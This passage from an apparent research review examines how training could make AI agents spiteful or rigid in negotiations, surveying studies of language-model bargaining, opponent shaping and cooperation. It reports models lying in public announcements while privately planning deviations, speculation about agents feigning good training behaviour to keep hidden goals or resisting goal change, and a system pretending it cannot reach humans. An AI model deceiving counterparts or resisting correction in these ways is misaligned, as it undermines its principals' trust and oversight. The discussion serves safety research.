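However much weight the agent gives to spite, it ranks the results of these games in the same order and plays the same way. Training on them therefore can't distinguish an agent that wants to win from one that wants its opponent to lose. Which motive emerges depends on what the model learned before and which is easier to learn.

The negotiation games may be more concerning than the board games. In GameSmith, the players value resources differently, so trades could benefit both, but the training still scores each game as a win for one side and a loss for the other, or as a draw. A model could learn from this that its counterpart's gain is always its own loss, and reasoning benchmarks can't detect whether it has.

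Other common training methods are less worrying. Li and colleagues note that developers often compare several answers to the same question and reinforce the better ones. This is a kind of ranking, but the answers don't interact, so the model can't move one up by sabotaging another. Some researchers also train models on games where both sides can gain. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) aims for agents that achieve good results for everyone but stop cooperating with a counterpart that exploits them.

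Training seems to affect how willing models are to cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso attributes the differences to how companies train their models. But a model that refuses to cooperate may simply be selfish rather than have conflict-prone preferences.

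Paying to punish is closer to spite. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested this on models that are now old, using games they played only once so that punishing couldn't win them better treatment later. In 98 of 100 trials, OpenAI's GPT-4o paid to punish a player who had failed to cooperate with someone else, but it did so in only 13 when the player had failed to cooperate with GPT-4o itself. For OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, the figures were 59 and 4. A vengeful agent would presumably care more about wrongs against itself, so a norm copied from people seems a better explanation than vengefulness. Models from Google and DeepSeek punished both kinds of offender in most trials, which could reflect either motive.

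A model's choices may also depend more on wording than on what it values. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models almost always cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, but chose erratically when the moves were called Circle and Square. A model that picks a move called "punish" could likewise be responding to the word.

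Language models have some stable preferences, but these don't always affect what they do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that five leading models consistently preferred some entities to others and gave donation advice that reflected those preferences. They found no evidence that the preferences affected how well the models performed complex tasks as agents. A model that dislikes a particular company might therefore criticize it without doing worse work for it.

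None of these studies shows a model valuing harm for its own sake. The test described earlier, in which an agent can secretly pay to harm a counterpart, could detect such a preference if researchers also varied the wording.

### Removing the pressure towards spite

Scoring agents on their own results instead of their rank removes the most direct incentive for spite. But the incentive to win concessions remains, and it made the two factories spiteful even though they were selected only for profit. To address that, Macé and colleagues suggest training agents without games like chicken, where one side's aggression makes the other's less rewarding.

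They also suggest rewarding agents for benefiting others. If A is rewarded for its lead over B, it gains 2 points by giving up 1 point to make B lose 3. If the developer also adds two thirds of B's score to A's reward, A loses 2 points of that credit and gains nothing overall. But if A could make B lose 6 points by giving up 1, it would still gain, so the developer would have to set the fraction according to the most harm A can do per point it gives up.

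Macé and colleagues would replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, as long as this doesn't interfere with safety methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Developers are more likely to agree if the replacement loses little performance. One comparison in GameSmith suggests the loss might be small. The small model scored 62.5 percent after learning from the larger model's play, and 60.8 percent after learning from the same amount of the larger model's work on ordinary reasoning problems. Playing against itself then added another 2.4 points, which the replacement would also have to match.

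Another option is to keep the zero-sum games and add tasks in which an agent loses points by harming the other side. A spiteful agent would then score worse than a selfish one, so the two could be distinguished during training.

For models that learn from human examples, developers could instruct the people providing them to avoid needless retaliation, or filter it out afterwards. Filtering would require more information than the retaliation itself, since fair-minded and spiteful people can reject the same offers. It might help to look at what the same person offers when the recipient cannot refuse.

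Developers could also search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it there. These tests would have to include events that ordinary training leaves out. For instance, if agents have learned to cooperate under the threat of endless punishment, developers would have to stage a betrayal to see how they respond. Macé and colleagues add that developers would still need a reliable way to tell spite from justified punishment, and evidence that removing spite doesn't make a system much less competitive.

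### Would a less spiteful agent be easier to exploit?

Spite can protect an agent from bad deals. In the data centre dispute, a spite weight of 0.5 raises the smallest share an agent will accept from 20 units to 40. If its counterpart knows the agent's minimum and can make a final offer, removing the spite could reduce the principal's share by up to 20 units.

*The evolution of fairness through spite* (Forber and Smead, 2014) found that spite can make populations fairer. Simulated players could offer each other half of a prize or a tenth. When players met at random, 71 percent of populations ended up making low offers and accepting them. When players had an extra 15 percent chance of meeting someone with a different strategy, no population did, and the average share of fair offers rose from 29 to 61 percent.

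Spite had this effect because a responder who rejects a tenth of the prize loses little, while the proposer loses nine times as much. When a responder rejects half, both lose the same amount, so a spiteful player gains no relative advantage. But many players in these populations were spiteful. They made low offers and rejected the low offers they received, so many deals failed.

Macé and colleagues take the objection seriously but doubt that it outweighs the benefits of removing spite. They expect other agents to react only weakly to the change, because those agents may not know how spiteful their counterpart is or may have settled on their demands before finding out. They also think that removing spite matters most when developers have failed to align a system with what people want, and that making such a system easier to exploit is less of a loss for people. They think reducing spite is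 moderately more likely to do good than harm.

The first part of their reply also weakens one reason to worry about spite. If other agents can't see an agent's preferences, removing its spite doesn't make it easier to exploit. But spite can't win it concessions either, so training is less likely to produce spite for that purpose. The objection is strongest when preferences are visible, which is also when the pressure to become spiteful is greatest.

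Even then, an agent can protect itself without valuing harm. For example, it can follow Yudkowsky's rule of rejecting unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable, which can deter a counterpart that knows about the rule.

### Do early preferences last?

Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because they expect these to outlast other traits. An agent has a reason to keep its goals, since a future version with different goals would not pursue the current ones. If this is right, a developer who failed at intent alignment (making a system that tries to do what its principal wants) might still prevent the system from being spiteful. The system would be less likely to fight other systems, including those that serve people well.

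Macé and colleagues consider two accounts of how an AI system's goals might form. In the first, early training has a lasting effect. An agent picks up rough motives, such as a desire to harm anyone who takes its resources, which later settle into a coherent goal. By then it understands training well enough to score highly whatever its goal is, so more training doesn't change the goal. To prevent spite, developers would have to predict which motives their training produces and what goal these would turn into. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, among others, has argued that it is very hard to predict what goal the motives would turn into. Macé and colleagues think the debate is too undeveloped for strong conclusions.

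In the second account, the order of training hardly matters. The result depends on what scores best and on the kinds of solution neural networks tend to learn. Making the scoring less competitive could then reduce spite directly, but only if the agent adopts the goal that the scoring rewards. If it behaves well in training only so that it can pursue another goal later, it could keep its spite and still score highly.

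Evidence from current models suggests that developers can't yet rely on either account. A few dozen questionnaire answers were enough to change the traits that Lulla and colleagues measured, so later training could presumably bring back spite that a developer had removed. Affonso also found that models' willingness to cooperate changes unpredictably between versions.

More capable models might do more to keep their goals. A model that understood how its behaviour in training shapes later versions could act to protect its goals, good or bad. If models become good at this, developers will have to remove spite before a model can defend it.

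## How could training produce inflexible bargaining?

An agent can bargain inflexibly, without being spiteful or deciding to commit, because it has learned only one way to settle a dispute. If all its training partners settled disputes the same way, it never had to learn what to do when a counterpart expects something else. In the data centre dispute, such an agent might keep asking for 56 units because its training partners always agreed to 56. Its counterpart would face the same choice as if the agent had committed to that demand.

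### Three fair ways to settle one game

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when developers train agents separately and release them without agreeing on how the agents should bargain. In the simplest test, two agents repeatedly choose between options B and S. The table gives their points per round, with the first agent's points first.

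| | Second agent chooses B | Second agent chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First agent chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both agents would rather match than not, but the first prefers to match on B and the second on S. A utilitarian standard, which maximises the total payoff, favours B because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2, while an egalitarian standard, which maximises the smaller payoff, favours S because 2 is more than 1.

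The product of the agents' gains, which the Nash standard maximises, is 4 for both B and S, but the agents can do better by tossing a coin that both can see. If they both choose B with probability $p$ and otherwise both choose S, the product of their expected points is

$$(2 + 2p)(2 - p) = 4 + 2p - 2p^2$$

This is largest when $p$ is one half, so a fair coin is best by the Nash standard and gives the agents 3 and 1.5 points on average.

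The standards give different answers because the game is asymmetric. If one match gave the agents 3 and 2 points and the other gave them 2 and 3, tossing a fair coin would give each agent 2.5 points on average and would be the best choice under every impartial standard. Impartial standards also rule out some demands. If one outcome gave the agents 15 and 10 points and the other gave them 1 and 11, the second wouldn't be the better choice under any impartial standard, so an agent that insisted on it couldn't defend its demand as fair.

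### When separately trained agents meet

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two kinds of algorithm known to produce cooperation. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent takes into account how its behaviour will change what its partner learns next, and the developer doesn't specify a standard of fairness. In the other, a variant of tit-for-tat, the agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen standard and another that minimises its partner's reward. It follows the first until it detects cheating, then switches to the second for a while to punish its partner. The researchers gave the tit-for-tat agents either the utilitarian standard or an inequity-averse one, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards from the total reward.

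The agents played the matching game and a more complex game on a grid, where a red agent and a blue agent collect coins. They can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, and these coins benefit one agent more than the other. Each of the other coins has a colour, and only the agent of that colour can collect it. The agents earn the highest total by always collecting the shared coins, but an inequity-averse standard also lets the less favoured agent sometimes take a coin of its own colour.

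For comparison, the researchers used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an ordinary coin game, which each have only one obvious way to cooperate. Separately trained agents typically cooperated in these games. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents that followed the same standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those that followed different standards did much worse.

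Nobody had given the LOLA agents conflicting standards in the matching game, but different runs of the same algorithm settled on different outcomes. Agents from different runs then often failed to match. In the coin game, LOLA mostly produced fairly equal outcomes, so pairing agents from different runs caused little extra failure.

The next table gives the results for the tit-for-tat agents in the coin game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and a score of 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the standards. The adaptive agents could follow either standard.

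| | Second agent utilitarian | Second agent inequity-averse | Second agent adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| First agent inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First agent adaptive | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different standards were disastrous in one arrangement and almost harmless in the other, probably because the agents clash only when each follows the standard that favours it, as in Kokotajlo's example. In the coin game, tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a different standard for cheating and punished it. In the matching game, they didn't see a mismatch as cheating, but they had no other way to respond to it.

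These were small networks that had exact information about each other's rewards and no way to communicate. Language models can explain what they consider fair, which might help them find a compromise. But real negotiators rarely know each other's rewards, so they could find it even harder to tell an honest disagreement from cheating.

### Agents that can switch standards

The adaptive agents in the table follow what Stastny and colleagues call norm-adaptive policies, which can apply different standards in different circumstances. Such an agent starts with one standard from a list. If its partner seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again at random from its list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of its standards. In the matching game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common. In the coin game, making just one agent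 adaptive raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was adaptive.

But a counterpart can exploit this flexibility. In the matching game, suppose the first agent accepts either the utilitarian or the egalitarian standard, and the second accepts only the egalitarian one. They settle on S, and the first agent gets 2 points per round instead of the 4 it would have preferred. The first agent still does better than if they had failed to match, but the second agent's developer now has a reason to leave the utilitarian standard off the list. If the first agent's developer leaves out the egalitarian standard for the same reason, the agents never match.

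Stastny and colleagues show that better design can't entirely remove this trade-off. Suppose each standard describes an equilibrium, so that neither agent would gain by departing from it alone. If the first agent sticks to the utilitarian standard against an egalitarian counterpart, it can't average more than 2 points, since otherwise it would gain by departing from the egalitarian agreement. Similarly, the second agent can't average more than 1. If either agent exceeds its limit, at least one agent's policy isn't part of such an equilibrium, and that agent is exploitable. Two agents that punish departures may do much worse than these limits, because each can treat the other's standard as cheating and keep punishing it.

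### When giving way rewards stubbornness

Training can also favour an inflexible agent because its counterparts adapt to it. Tore Ellingsen's *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (1997) studies this using a model with obstinate bargainers and others that adjust to their opponents.

Suppose a developer trains a large population of agents on the data centre dispute. Some always insist on exactly 50 units, the rest are flexible, and they all get 50. If an agent that always demands 60 joins them, it does better than the others once more than three quarters of its counterparts give way, as noted earlier. The flexible agents do no harm themselves, but a large enough share of them makes it advantageous to demand more than 50.

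If being flexible has even a small disadvantage, such as requiring extra computation, and there are no greedy agents, the agents that insist on 50 gradually replace the flexible ones. The population becomes completely rigid but stays peaceful. Conflict becomes a danger when these agents meet another developer's agents, which have settled on demanding 56. Neither side has any experience of giving way, so they fight over 6 units.

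Flexibility is more useful when greedy agents are already common, because giving way to them is better than fighting. Even so, some greedy agents survive. Suppose that all agents either demand 60 or are flexible, and that flexibility costs $c$ units per dispute. The two types do equally well when the share of greedy agents is

$$\frac{10 + c}{30}$$

With no cost, this is one third, as in the lock-in game. A cost of 2 units raises it to 40 percent.

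Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi reached a similar conclusion in *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining* (2003), which asks where the obstinate bargainers in models like Abreu and Gul's come from. They assumed that rational bargainers incur a payoff penalty for their greater sophistication. A population can then be stable only if it includes some bargainers that aren't fully rational, however small the penalty is. If the same holds for AI training, developers can't count on competition to eliminate obstinate agents.

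### Extorting an agent that learns

An agent can also exploit a counterpart that is still learning. Suppose A and B repeatedly play the sabotage game described earlier, in which each gets 50 units if both honour their deal and 20 if both sabotage. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in such a game can use a strategy they called extortion, which forces its own gain above 20 units to be a fixed multiple of its opponent's, whatever the opponent does. If A sets the multiple at 3, B does best by always honouring the deal, and A then averages about 59 units and B about 33.

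Extortion fails when both agents try it. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be their average gains over 20 units, and $k_A$ and $k_B$ the multiples they try to enforce, both above 1. Then

$$g_A = k_A g_B \quad \text{and} \quad g_B = k_B g_A, \quad \text{so} \quad g_A = k_A k_B g_A$$

Since $k_A k_B$ is more than 1, both gains must be zero. The agents sabotage each other and get 20 units each, although neither wanted to harm the other.

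Learning agents can discover even more profitable forms of exploitation on their own. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models (about 2 billion parameters each) on simple repeated games. One model was an ordinary learner, which updated after every 20-round episode and treated its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. The other, the shaper, updated only after every five episodes, so its training rewarded choices that steered what the ordinary learner learned.

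In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and got 1 point each per round. A shaper got 3.96 points per round, more than Press and Dyson's strategies could achieve, while its opponent got 0.10. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep its opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing.

In the game of chicken, the shaper almost stopped swerving near the start of training, so its opponent always learned to swerve. The shaper averaged 2.98 points and its opponent 1.01. When two ordinary learners played each other, one learned to swerve and the other to go straight in each run, so each averaged 2 points over many runs.

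Two agents that had each learned to go straight in this way would crash when they first met. Garcia Segura and colleagues mainly paired shapers with ordinary learners, so it is unclear how quickly two shapers would adapt to each other. Results for LOLA, an earlier opponent-shaping method, suggest that the outcome depends on the game. In Stastny and colleagues' experiments, separately trained LOLA agents cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma but often failed in the matching game, where each had learned to expect a different outcome.

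Shaping can also help both sides. In a stag hunt, where two players do best by hunting a stag together but can safely hunt hares alone, ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points each. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. The danger therefore comes from combining the ability to influence an opponent's learning with a reward for winning at its expense. All these agents chose between two moves without talking, and larger models that can reason and negotiate may be harder to influence.

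### What reinforcement learning does to agreement rates

Some of the earliest evidence on negotiation in ordinary language comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats et al., 2017), mentioned earlier. The researchers trained small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls with a partner by exchanging messages. The two sides valued the items differently, and neither scored without a deal. One network only imitated human negotiators. Another began the same way, then practised against a fixed copy of the imitator using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns more reward. The researchers also tested a version of the second network that simulated how the conversation might continue before choosing each reply.

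| | Deals with the imitator | Deals with people | Agent's points per deal with people | Agent's points per game with people | Person's points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.9% | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.9% | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Reinforcement learning and simulation | 94.4% | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The imitator was too willing to compromise, so an agent lost little by being tough with it. People resisted more, so although the toughest agent got better deals from them, it reached so many fewer deals that its average score fell slightly. The scores of the people it dealt with fell much more.

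An agent can have the same problem if it practises only with copies of itself. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used a version of the same task to train GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The model negotiated with itself and then learned from the conversations that scored above average. When each side was scored on its own points, the agreement rate rose from 6.8 to 96.4 percent between copies and from 13.3 to 76.5 percent with people. Much of this improvement came from learning the rules.

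Liao and colleagues also tried scoring each side by its lead over the other, equivalent to a spite weight of 1. The copies still got better at agreeing with each other, but in preliminary tests even the best of these models routinely failed to make deals with people. High agreement in training therefore doesn't rule out inflexibility, because the copies may just have learned the same convention.

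Developers now have a commercial reason to make language models tougher negotiators. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that leading models often gave up contested positions after little resistance. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on six kinds of negotiation and scheduling task. When the model was the buyer, the share of its opening offers that were below its target price rose from 3 percent before training to 78 percent after. Its learning carried over to tasks with a similar structure, so stubbornness might too.

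A model can become extremely stubborn partway through training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters against a fixed seller. Its reward was the share of the possible gains it captured, or zero if there was no deal. The buyer soon learned to open with very low offers. Between the 12th and 20th rounds of training, its offers were so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock. It then learned to concede more, and later to combine low offers with better persuasion. By the end, it made a deal in 92 percent of test cases where one was possible, up from 73 percent before training.

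The trained buyer made a deal only 75 percent of the time against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller that it hadn't trained with. As a buyer against the same seller, GPT-5.4 made a deal 91 percent of the time, but the trained buyer's average reward was more than twice as high. A developer who looked only at the buyer's reward would therefore choose the trained buyer, even though it missed more deals.

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) reports a clearer case of inflexibility in a very small model. Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters to negotiate contracts against buyers from OpenAI's GPT family. When they trained the smallest seller with unusually large updates, its share of successful negotiations fell from 93.9 to 87.6 percent. In the failures, it repeated much the same refusal in all twelve of its turns, although its training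 penalised failing to reach a deal more than accepting the worst possible contract. It scored better than before against a new GPT buyer but no better against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. It also produced garbled and repetitive text, so the training may have damaged the model more than it taught it to be tough.

By the end of training, the 12- and 31-billion-parameter sellers got better terms and still made a deal at least 99.8 percent of the time. This suggests that more capable models can learn to be tough without becoming rigid. However, the buyers hadn't been trained to resist, and their instructions told them to prefer any acceptable deal to none. Tabacof and Joglekar didn't test tough sellers against equally tough buyers.

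Reinforcement learning can also make an agent more flexible. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained models to imitate another model negotiating with itself. This cut the rate at which a 14-billion-parameter seller made deals with GPT-4.1 from 97.3 to 49.3 percent, although the seller got better prices when it sold. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 99.0 percent, but the seller lost its gains on price.

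The change was in the seller's interest. After imitation, the sellers captured at most 68 percent of the possible gains in any price range, and only 49.3 percent of negotiations succeeded, so they captured less than 34 percent of the gains on average. After reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter seller captured 40.2 percent of the gains per deal, and almost every negotiation succeeded. The network in the 2017 experiment started out too soft and this seller too tough, but training moved both towards what worked best against their training partners.

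If failed negotiations earn no reward and agents practise resolving real disagreements, training may increase agreement. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) reports on language models that took on different personas and tried to reach a shared position. During training, their agreement rate rose from about 92 to 97 percent, and they needed fewer rounds to agree. Testing such models with counterparts from other developers, which may have learned different conventions, would be more informative.

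### Rigidity put in by design

Developers and principals sometimes want an agent to be inflexible. Liu and colleagues gave their buyer the maximum penalty for offering more than its budget, and the share of negotiations in which it went over budget fell from about 10 percent to 0.1 percent. Without a firm limit, an agent that learns to close deals may accept bad ones. Bergemann and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter seller, with a reward that didn't directly penalise selling at a loss. In negotiations with one buyer where no price could benefit both sides, the seller agreed to sell at a loss 0.25 percent of the time before this training and 6.5 percent after it.

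A fixed minimum can prevent a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting if principals set it above what they would get without a deal, or if circumstances change after they set it. Suppose each company in the data centre dispute tells its agent never to accept less than 30 units. With 100 units to divide, the agents can easily agree. Then a fire destroys half the machines, leaving 50 units. A fight would destroy 60 percent of what remains, so each side could expect only 10 units from fighting. An even split would give each company 25, but both agents have to refuse it.

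The companies could avoid this by telling their agents why they chose the minimum, or by letting the agents ask for new instructions. Asking for new instructions fails if the agents can't reach anyone in time. Allowing it also weakens an agent's position if the counterpart knows that the agent's company might give in.

Rules meant to keep AI systems safe can also make them bargain less flexibly. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This rule seems a sensible protection against a system that drifts away from what people want, but it could also stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats away from what its principal cares about. For example, the system might start to care about some harmless computation, so that an opponent would threaten that instead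 of people.

In DiGiovanni's example, a war between AI systems has wiped out humanity, so nobody is left to approve the change. A less extreme conflict could cause the same problem by cutting off communication. DiGiovanni suggests allowing an exception when the change is a surrogate goal and the system can't consult humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. The risk depends on how reliably the system can recognise both conditions. A system that wanted to change its values for other reasons might wrongly conclude, or pretend, that it couldn't reach anyone.

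## What do language models do in negotiations and simulated crises?

Companies already let AI agents negotiate for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Walmart, which uses agents from the company Pactum to agree contracts with thousands of suppliers. Two such agents may miss a deal through a bargaining error, by overlooking it or losing track of what they had agreed. But one of them may also have seen the deal and preferred to do without it, or have committed itself to a demand that ruled it out. Greater ability should reduce errors, but it wouldn't make a spiteful agent less spiteful or release an agent from a binding demand.

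In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models made many errors but showed little evidence of spite. Few of these experiments let agents make binding commitments.

### Deals that one model can find but two miss

In the game used in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents share a pool of resources. Each agent has private projects, such as one that turns three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, neither agent scores in that round. Pairs drawn from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds.

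The researchers used only scenarios that each model could solve alone when it saw both sides' projects, so the puzzle itself wasn't too hard. When the agents' goals conflicted most, they found the best joint allocation in only 33 percent of rounds. Agents that couldn't exchange messages found it in 7.5 percent, so talking helped. Even when their goals were fully compatible, agents that could talk missed the best allocation in about 30 percent of rounds.

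Pairs of different models often did better than pairs of copies. In the most competitive scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8 percent of the best possible joint reward, compared with 63.7 percent for two copies of Claude and 68.2 percent for two copies of GPT-5 mini. Stastny and colleagues' separately trained agents often failed to coordinate, but unlike the language models, they couldn't talk to each other and didn't share a background of training on human writing.

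One common error was what Yao and colleagues call stubborn anchoring, in which the agents repeated a workable allocation that wasn't the best one. They did this in 29 percent of the 339 rounds where they had settled on such an allocation. But after a round in which their orders exceeded the supply, they repeated those orders only 0.6 percent of the time. An agent with an inflexible commitment would keep making its demand after a clash. These agents were more like negotiators who agree to split the data centre evenly and never notice a trade that would benefit both companies.

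To test whether hidden information was the cause, the researchers ran 120 more games with Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini in which both agents could see all the projects from the start.

| | Projects private | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which orders exceeded supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Share of the best possible joint reward | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint allocation | 52.9% | 50.0% |
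| Workable but inferior allocations repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |

Full information prevented some clashes but made the agents less flexible, because they agreed on a plan early and didn't revisit it. So better disclosure may do little for agents that stop looking for a better deal, even though it should help when agents are bluffing about their strength.

### Nearly every negotiation can end in a deal, but late

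Language models almost always reach a deal when the task is a straightforward sale. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The agents made a deal 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the possible gains, before subtracting any cost of delay.

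Liang and Xu compared language models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given what it has inferred from the other's offers. Negotiators in that equilibrium would need 1.25 rounds on average, while the models took 2.98. If the gains from a deal shrink with each round, the delay reduces them by 21 to 34 percent, depending on how impatient the parties are. Liang and Xu treat this loss as a stress test, not an estimate of what a real company would lose from a few more messages.

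The most capable models took 3.25 rounds and captured 98.9 percent of the possible gains, while the least capable took 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0 percent. The most capable models seem to have used the extra rounds to search for better contracts, rather than to wait for the other side to give in, as in the war of attrition in Abreu and Gul's model. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, and the most capable models never did.

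Models from different companies seem to have learned different norms for splitting the gains from a deal. When copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer got about 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Differences like these could cause a normative disagreement, but models from different companies usually adapted to each other, and the agreement rate of 98.9 percent includes their negotiations.

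The experiment also illustrates how easily a prompt can shape an agent's preferences. Liang and Xu told the agents how much each side would lose by waiting, and these numbers accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the agents divided the gains. A company can therefore make its agent more patient than the company itself is, just as Schelling's bargainers sent representatives with stricter instructions. But when the researchers removed the cost of delay from the prompts, the agents haggled for longer. If both companies choose very patient agents, both may wait longer for a deal.

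A high agreement rate can also hide how well an agent bargains. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 price negotiations each, always against the same simulated counterpart. The leading models reached almost every available deal, but they differed in how much they gained and how reliably they followed the rules. In some negotiations, no price could benefit both sides, so the right choice was to walk away. Counting only deals would reward an agent for making a deal in these cases.

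### Many models concede too readily

Several experiments support Hua and colleagues' finding that leading models give way easily, although measures of rigidity can be confusing.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people who had negotiated over the same house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 100 times. People typically settled in the middle, at $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. Some models revealed the seller's minimum early in the talks, against their instructions.

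To measure how the two sides conceded, Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers and calculated a concession-rigidity index:

$$\text{CRI} = 1 - \frac{1.32}{|a|\,T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $a$ measures how abruptly the offers change, and $1.32/|a|$ is roughly the number of rounds in which a negotiator does most of its conceding. If that number is 2 out of 8 rounds, the index is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. If the negotiator concedes steadily throughout, the index is close to zero. Human buyers scored 0.64 and human sellers 0.72. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer.

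The index measures how concentrated the concessions are, not how large, though Shah and colleagues interpret the lowest score as a sign of over-compliance. GPT-4.1-mini's offers as a buyer centred on $225,000, which is also what it typically paid, so it seems to have conceded almost nothing. GPT-4o-mini was the most rigid seller by this index but still sold at its minimum price. Prices are a better guide here than the index, and they suggest that the sellers conceded too much.

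Bargaining power also had little effect on the prices the models reached. In a further test, the researchers varied how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. When GPT-4.1-nano had details of the house and the local market, its typical price was $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer was stronger. Neither side had chosen to bind itself to that price, and the buyer accepted it, though a negotiator with a fixed idea of the right price can look committed to it.

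These were small models, and newer ones have replaced them. Shah and colleagues concluded that better models don't negotiate better, but they compared only these four. Liang and Xu's larger comparison found that more capable models did clearly better, at least at avoiding bad contracts and finding good ones.

A language model can understand what the other side wants and still concede too much. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car, with ten terms such as price, delivery date and warranty. In some trials, one side received a ranked list of what the other wanted, and its written reasoning showed that it understood the list. But when only the seller had such a list, the buyer's average score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller used what it knew to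 please the buyer, often without asking for anything in return.

The final price depended much more on the first offer than on how much either side cared about price. This gives an agent an incentive to open with an extreme demand. In the data centre dispute, if B's agent tends to settle near A's first offer, A can get many of the benefits of locking in a high demand without binding itself.

The same agents also failed to reach a deal in 12 to 22 percent of trials, depending on who had information, with 100 trials in each condition. A deal that both sides preferred to walking away was always available, because their acceptable ranges overlapped on every term and walking away was worth no more to either side than the worst contract it was allowed to accept. Making agents state what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer didn't help. Among agents that knew each other's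 preferences, the failure rate was 13 percent without this step and 20 percent with it. Each proposal looked sensible, but the agents didn't build on each other's.

### Announcements that don't bind

Language models often don't do what they say they will. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models on six simple games, each played once. The models departed from their public announcements in about 57 percent of scenarios. Most of the models showed no sign in their reasoning that they knew they were breaking a promise.

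Shi and colleagues classified each broken promise by its effect on the agent's own payoff and on the group. Some broken promises hurt no one. The category closest to spite is sabotage, where an agent leaves both itself and the group worse off. But a confused agent could do this too, so counting sabotaging choices wouldn't be enough to show that a model values harm.

In a later experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three frontier models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, over ten rounds. When the models departed from an announcement, they had usually written in the private plan that they would, and in the conditions with the most deception this was true of more than 90 percent of departures. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every promise in another.

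Some models also treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk, game theorists' term for statements that don't bind the speaker or directly affect payoffs. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. An agent that treats its own announcements as binding may gain little from them if its counterpart has learned that announcements mean nothing. In a game of chicken, for example, it might announce that it will go straight and then do so, while the other agent assumes it is bluffing.

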